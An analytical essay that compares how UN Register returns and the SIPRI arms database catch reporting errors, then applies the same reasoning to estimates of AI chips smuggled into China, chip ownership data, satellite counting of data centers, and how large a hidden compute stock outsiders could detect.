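| | UN Register | SIPRI database |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the entry | Governments | Researchers |
| Entries for one transfer | Up to two | One |
| Unknown quantity | Blank or no entry | Estimate in brackets |
| Leased weapons | Each government decides | Yes, for leases of at least three months |
| Engines and other major parts | No | Yes, if they come from a different supplier |
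| Production under licence | Mostly no | Yes |
| Buyers | UN members | Also Taiwan, rebel groups and international organizations |

SIPRI can count the Russian-designed tanks that Indian factories built under licence and that India left out of its return. It excludes museum pieces because it counts only weapons going to an armed force or a similar body. But its figures for secret transfers are only as accurate as the published information about them.

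### The Egyptian F-16s

The American return for 2013 listed 20 F-16 fighters delivered to Egypt, on top of seven reported for 2012. Someone with only the Register could not have known whether the figure was right. Even if Egypt had reported a different number, that person would not have known which government was wrong.

SIPRI could settle the matter from public records, which showed that the United States had delivered only eight aircraft before it suspended most military aid to Egypt. The US return listed 20, the number Egypt had ordered, so an American official may have entered the order total as deliveries, although SIPRI does not give a cause. If the United States had then listed the last 12 for 2015, when they arrived, the Register would have shown 32 aircraft delivered from an order for 20.

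The evidence for eight was strong because it accounted for the whole order. The suspension explained why the other 12 were missing, and their later arrival confirmed that they were not sent in 2013. SIPRI also found that the United States had not reported 12 F-16s delivered to Oman in 2014, or two missile-armed ships for Egypt that were handed over in 2013 and shipped in 2014.

Public sources do not always explain a discrepancy. In 2016 the United States reported delivering 36 M-ATV armoured vehicles to Saudi Arabia in 2015. Aude Fleurant, who directed SIPRI's work on arms and military spending, wrote for the Forum on the Arms Trade that other sources indicated that many more were delivered in 2014 or 2015. SIPRI did not know why the US report left them out.

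Outside evidence can also show where weapons went after a correctly reported transfer. In 2008 pirates seized a ship carrying Ukrainian weapons to Kenya, shortly after Ukraine had reported exporting tanks and artillery to Kenya in its 2007 return. According to Holtom and colleagues, journalists and investigators working with the United Nations found that at least some of the weapons supplied to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. A matching return from Kenya would not have revealed this onward transfer.

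### When agreement is not confirmation

SIPRI draws on the same official returns that it helps to check. France's return for 2017, for example, gave numbers of armoured vehicles that no other public source had published. If SIPRI's researchers entered those numbers, the database would match the return, but the match would not independently confirm the numbers.

Suppose a return gives a wrong number 10 percent of the time. A second source copies the return with probability *c*, and otherwise makes the same mistake independently 10 percent of the time. The chance that both are wrong is then 0.1 × (*c* + 0.1 × (1 − *c*)). That is 1 percent if the second source never copies, 5.5 percent if it copies half the time, and 10 percent if it always copies, the same as for the return alone.

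It is not always obvious when reports share a source. Five newspapers may have rewritten one press release, or two researchers may have interviewed the same smuggler. Readers of the SIPRI database cannot easily check for this, because SIPRI does not publish its record of the sources for each entry. The World Peace Foundation's *Just how big is the international arms trade?* makes a similar complaint about two series of American estimates, whose sources outsiders cannot inspect.

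Disagreement between sources is more informative than agreement, since a source that contradicts the return cannot have copied the number from it. The F-16 case is therefore good evidence, even though SIPRI gets some of its information about American exports from the American government. Pentagon or State Department publications listed many of the transfers missing from the American returns. These offices kept their own records, so they did not repeat the mistake. They would be a much poorer check on a deliberate lie, because the government could tell all its offices to repeat it.

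### Estimating smuggled chips from two sides

In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many restricted AI chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. It based one estimate on chips diverted from lawful supply chains outside China and another on resale in the black market inside China.

Comparing seller-side and buyer-side estimates of chip smuggling is much like comparing exports with imports. Every smuggled chip must leave a lawful seller and then reach a buyer in China, so the two totals should be about the same. But neither side files a report, so researchers reconstruct both totals from partial evidence and can't match them chip by chip.

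To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed 12 cases from indictments and news reports, involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about 250,000 of these. Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It counted between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips unaccounted for at Megaspeed. It then raised the total to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

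To estimate smuggling through resellers, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the chips each sold. *The Wall Street Journal* had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and *The New York Times* nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, each generally selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in all. Epoch AI also assumed that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which would raise the 2024 total to roughly 145,000. Its full calculation for 2024 and 2025 gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

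| Estimate to the end of 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The ranges come from Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with randomly chosen values for each uncertain quantity. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities.

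Averaging also narrowed the range, giving a combined lower limit of 290,000, which is higher than either side's own lower limit. The narrower range is justified only if the errors on the two sides are largely unrelated, and they may not be. Five of the 12 diversion cases, all small, also appear on the resale list. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers had brought more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China between April and July 2025, and it repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers. Epoch AI could not tell how many of those servers were also in the Supermicro indictment.

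### The assumption behind the wide range

The detection rate, the share of smuggling that journalists or investigators have found, has the largest effect on the diversion estimate. Epoch AI used a median of about 25 percent, based partly on evidence that detection rates are 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. The main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, while a note gives 10 to 60 percent.

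A simplified calculation shows the effect. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for Supermicro and Megaspeed, plus the smaller cases, comes to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median discount for inaccurate reporting, 20 percent, reduces that to about 150,000. The total depends on what share of all smuggling this represents:

| Share detected | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
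| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

These totals cover nearly the whole diversion range. Counting none or all of the Megaspeed chips has a smaller effect, changing the 150,000 to about 110,000 or 200,000. At a detection rate of 25 percent, the total would then be between 440,000 and 800,000.

Epoch AI argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to stop, because an investigator who catches a regular smuggler also learns about earlier shipments. This is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with AI chips.

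Serial numbers could be used to estimate how many chips have been diverted to China. Suppose investigators had a list of 150,000 chips that disappeared outside China and another of 50,000 chips on sale inside it. If 12,500 chips appeared on both lists, the first list would include a quarter of the chips on sale. If it also included a quarter of all diverted chips, the total would be 150,000 / 0.25 = 600,000. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The method fails if chips on one list are unusually likely to be on the other, for example because a reporter found the Chinese seller through an American court case.

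### What the rival estimates share

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed earlier, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), that smugglers would bring only hundreds of chips into China that year, or perhaps the low thousands, but thought they could reach tens of thousands a year if they tried. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

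The 2025 paper simulated two routes. In one, shell companies bought small batches from resellers. In the other, cloud companies acting as fronts bought large batches and re-exported some of the chips. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called this evidence patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and more than one may advertise the same chips.

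ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure of 140,000 to 2025 by adding 312,000 for that year, for a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The table uses Epoch AI's conversion of the CNAS estimate, which is lower because Epoch AI allowed for older, slower chips among the 140,000.

| H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as Epoch AI converted it | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
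| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are closer in number of chips, at about 378,000 for CNAS and ChinaTalk together and 466,000 for Epoch AI. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell series. That series includes the B200, which has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

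The overlap between the three estimates' ranges offers limited reassurance because the estimates share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its number of sellers for 2024 and most of its figures for sales per seller from there. All three estimates depend heavily on a few newspaper investigations, and the two later ones also use the Supermicro indictment. If the reporters overstated the number of active sellers, all three estimates could be too high.

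A single case can also change an estimate substantially. The Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000. The guilty plea in that case and the blacklisting of Megaspeed both came after Epoch AI published its estimate, and either could change its assumptions about how many chips reached China.

### Who owns the chips

Estimates of lawful chip ownership have a firmer basis, because listed companies publish accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip ownership data first estimates the number of chips from chipmakers' revenue and typical prices. Epoch then allocates Nvidia's chips to buyers using the company's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' own spending. Nvidia has said, for example, that its largest cloud and internet customers account for about half of its data center revenue.

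Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google has about a quarter, including nearly 4 million H100-equivalents of its own chips, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

One of the best checks concerns CoreWeave, a cloud company that publishes its power capacity. Epoch AI used that capacity to estimate how many chips the company had added, and calculated that renting out its chips should have brought in about $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. The chip estimate did not use the revenue figure, so the agreement supports the estimate, although Epoch AI had to assume rental prices and how busy the chips were.

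The estimates are weaker where smuggling is most likely. About a quarter of the computing power in Nvidia's chips belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot break down fully, including the smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI also assumes that chips Nvidia attributes to its biggest customers did not go to China, since most smuggled chips appear to pass through server makers or smaller Asian cloud companies.

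Governments couldn't use the data as a register by country, either. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the data show who owns the chips, not where they are, and an American company may put its chips anywhere. The figures also mostly record when chipmakers delivered to their immediate customers, often server makers, so the chips may not start running in a data center until weeks or months later.

### Counting chips from the air

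For location, Epoch AI keeps a separate database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers find sites through news reports, company statements and satellite images, then look for building permits and other documents. AI data centers give off so much heat that most have rows of cooling units outside or on the roof.

From the images, researchers go through three steps:

1. They count the cooling units and estimate how much heat each can remove from its type, its size and its number of fans.
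2. They convert the total into IT power, the electricity available to the computers.
3. They divide the IT power by the power needed for each chip, including its share of the server and network.

At Google's data center in Omaha, an image showed seven cooling towers on one building, from which Epoch AI's model estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave a figure equivalent to about 212 megawatts. Estimates are not usually this close, and Epoch AI says that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the real ones about 80 percent of the time. When researchers mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

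The last step adds another uncertainty, because images don't show which chips are inside. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 68,000 H100s, at 1,472 watts each including their share of other equipment, or about 48,000 B200s, at 2,080 watts each. The B200s would have the computing power of 120,000 H100s. Researchers usually infer the model from what the owner was buying at the time, which they can't do if they don't know who the owner is.

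As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites it lists are in the United States. Other lists of data centers also vary in completeness and accuracy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

### How large a hidden stock would show

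Other governments could compare these estimates with a Chinese compute declaration. If China declared only lawful imports and Chinese-made chips, ChinaTalk's figures suggest a total of about 1.36 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips gives the stock that outsiders would expect at the end of 2025:

| Source of chips | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
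| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Total | 2.02 million | About 1.5–3.0 million |

The total's range is approximate and assumes the errors in the three estimates are unrelated. It may be too narrow, because ChinaTalk took many of the figures behind the first two rows from Epoch AI.

A declaration of 1.36 million would fall below the range, so other governments would have good reason to challenge it. If China also declared half of the smuggled chips, its total would be 1.69 million, well within the range, and other governments could not tell from the estimates that anything was missing.

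At these levels of uncertainty, outsiders could detect a hidden stock of about 500,000 H100-equivalents or more, roughly a quarter of the expected total. A country could still hide almost as much computing power as the American AI company xAI had in its two main data centers at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at about 550,000 H100-equivalents.

The comparison also depends on the unit of the declaration. A reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article cites a Chinese official speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). The comment does not specify whether these are 8-bit or 16-bit calculations. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit calculations per second as 16-bit ones, so the figure could mean 800,000 H100-equivalents if it counts 8-bit calculations, or 1.6 million if it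 counts 16-bit ones. Only the lower total would contradict the estimates.

The comparison would need to leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk puts these at about 1 million H100-equivalents, which brings its total to 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second writer for the newsletter estimated how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, so their agreement is more meaningful than the agreement between CNAS and ChinaTalk. But the range is so wide that the two figures could match by chance.

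Satellite images would help most if a country hid its chips in a few large data centers. An undeclared data center with 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts, and inspectors could ask about it without knowing the national total. But a country could spread 500,000 H100s across ten sites of about 74 megawatts each. Epoch AI acknowledges that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power that its database misses.

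### Objections to outside estimates

Much of the evidence on smuggling comes from newspapers. Journalists interview sellers who want customers and may boast, while a company that arranges its own smuggling has no reason to talk. Epoch AI allows for both problems by discounting the allegations and raising the resale total to account for chips that bypass the market. When reporters published less about the number of sellers in 2025, it widened its range for that number to between 20 and 200 instead of assuming that the trade had shrunk. These adjustments make the range more realistic but don't supply the missing evidence.

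Coverage is also poorest for the countries that publish least. SIPRI makes cautious estimates, so a country that discloses little about its weapons purchases may look less well armed than a similar one with an open parliament. Information from exporting governments and manufacturers fills part of this gap for arms, as BAE Systems' did for Saudi Arabia, and chipmakers' accounts do the same for imported chips. No foreign seller reports the chips China makes itself. Satellites can photograph any country, and Epoch AI includes smaller sites outside the United States to improve the balance. But researchers rely on local permits to confirm what the images show, and many governments do not publish them.

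Researchers can also decline to give a figure. SIPRI published no total for Middle Eastern military spending in 2015, partly because wars had disrupted reporting and some large spenders released no budgets. A treaty body could likewise decline to estimate how many chips a country has, though a government might then learn that it can avoid challenge by keeping its chips secret.

A Chinese official might object that the smuggling estimates come from American organizations using American court cases. In the paper that contains its 2025 estimate, CNAS also recommended increasing the budget of the office that enforces export controls by 64 percent, and a high estimate helps that argument. ChinaTalk describes China as an adversary that the United States should monitor. The estimates may still be sound, but a government accused of hiding chips would not accept them as neutral.

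CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI have all published code for their estimates, which partly answers the objection. A Chinese institute could set the detection rate to 80 percent and recalculate the total, but it would still be relying on the cases American prosecutors had chosen to bring. An outside body can find fault with powerful Western governments, as SIPRI did in its 2015 review, which criticized the American and British returns at length and praised those of Ukraine and Turkey.
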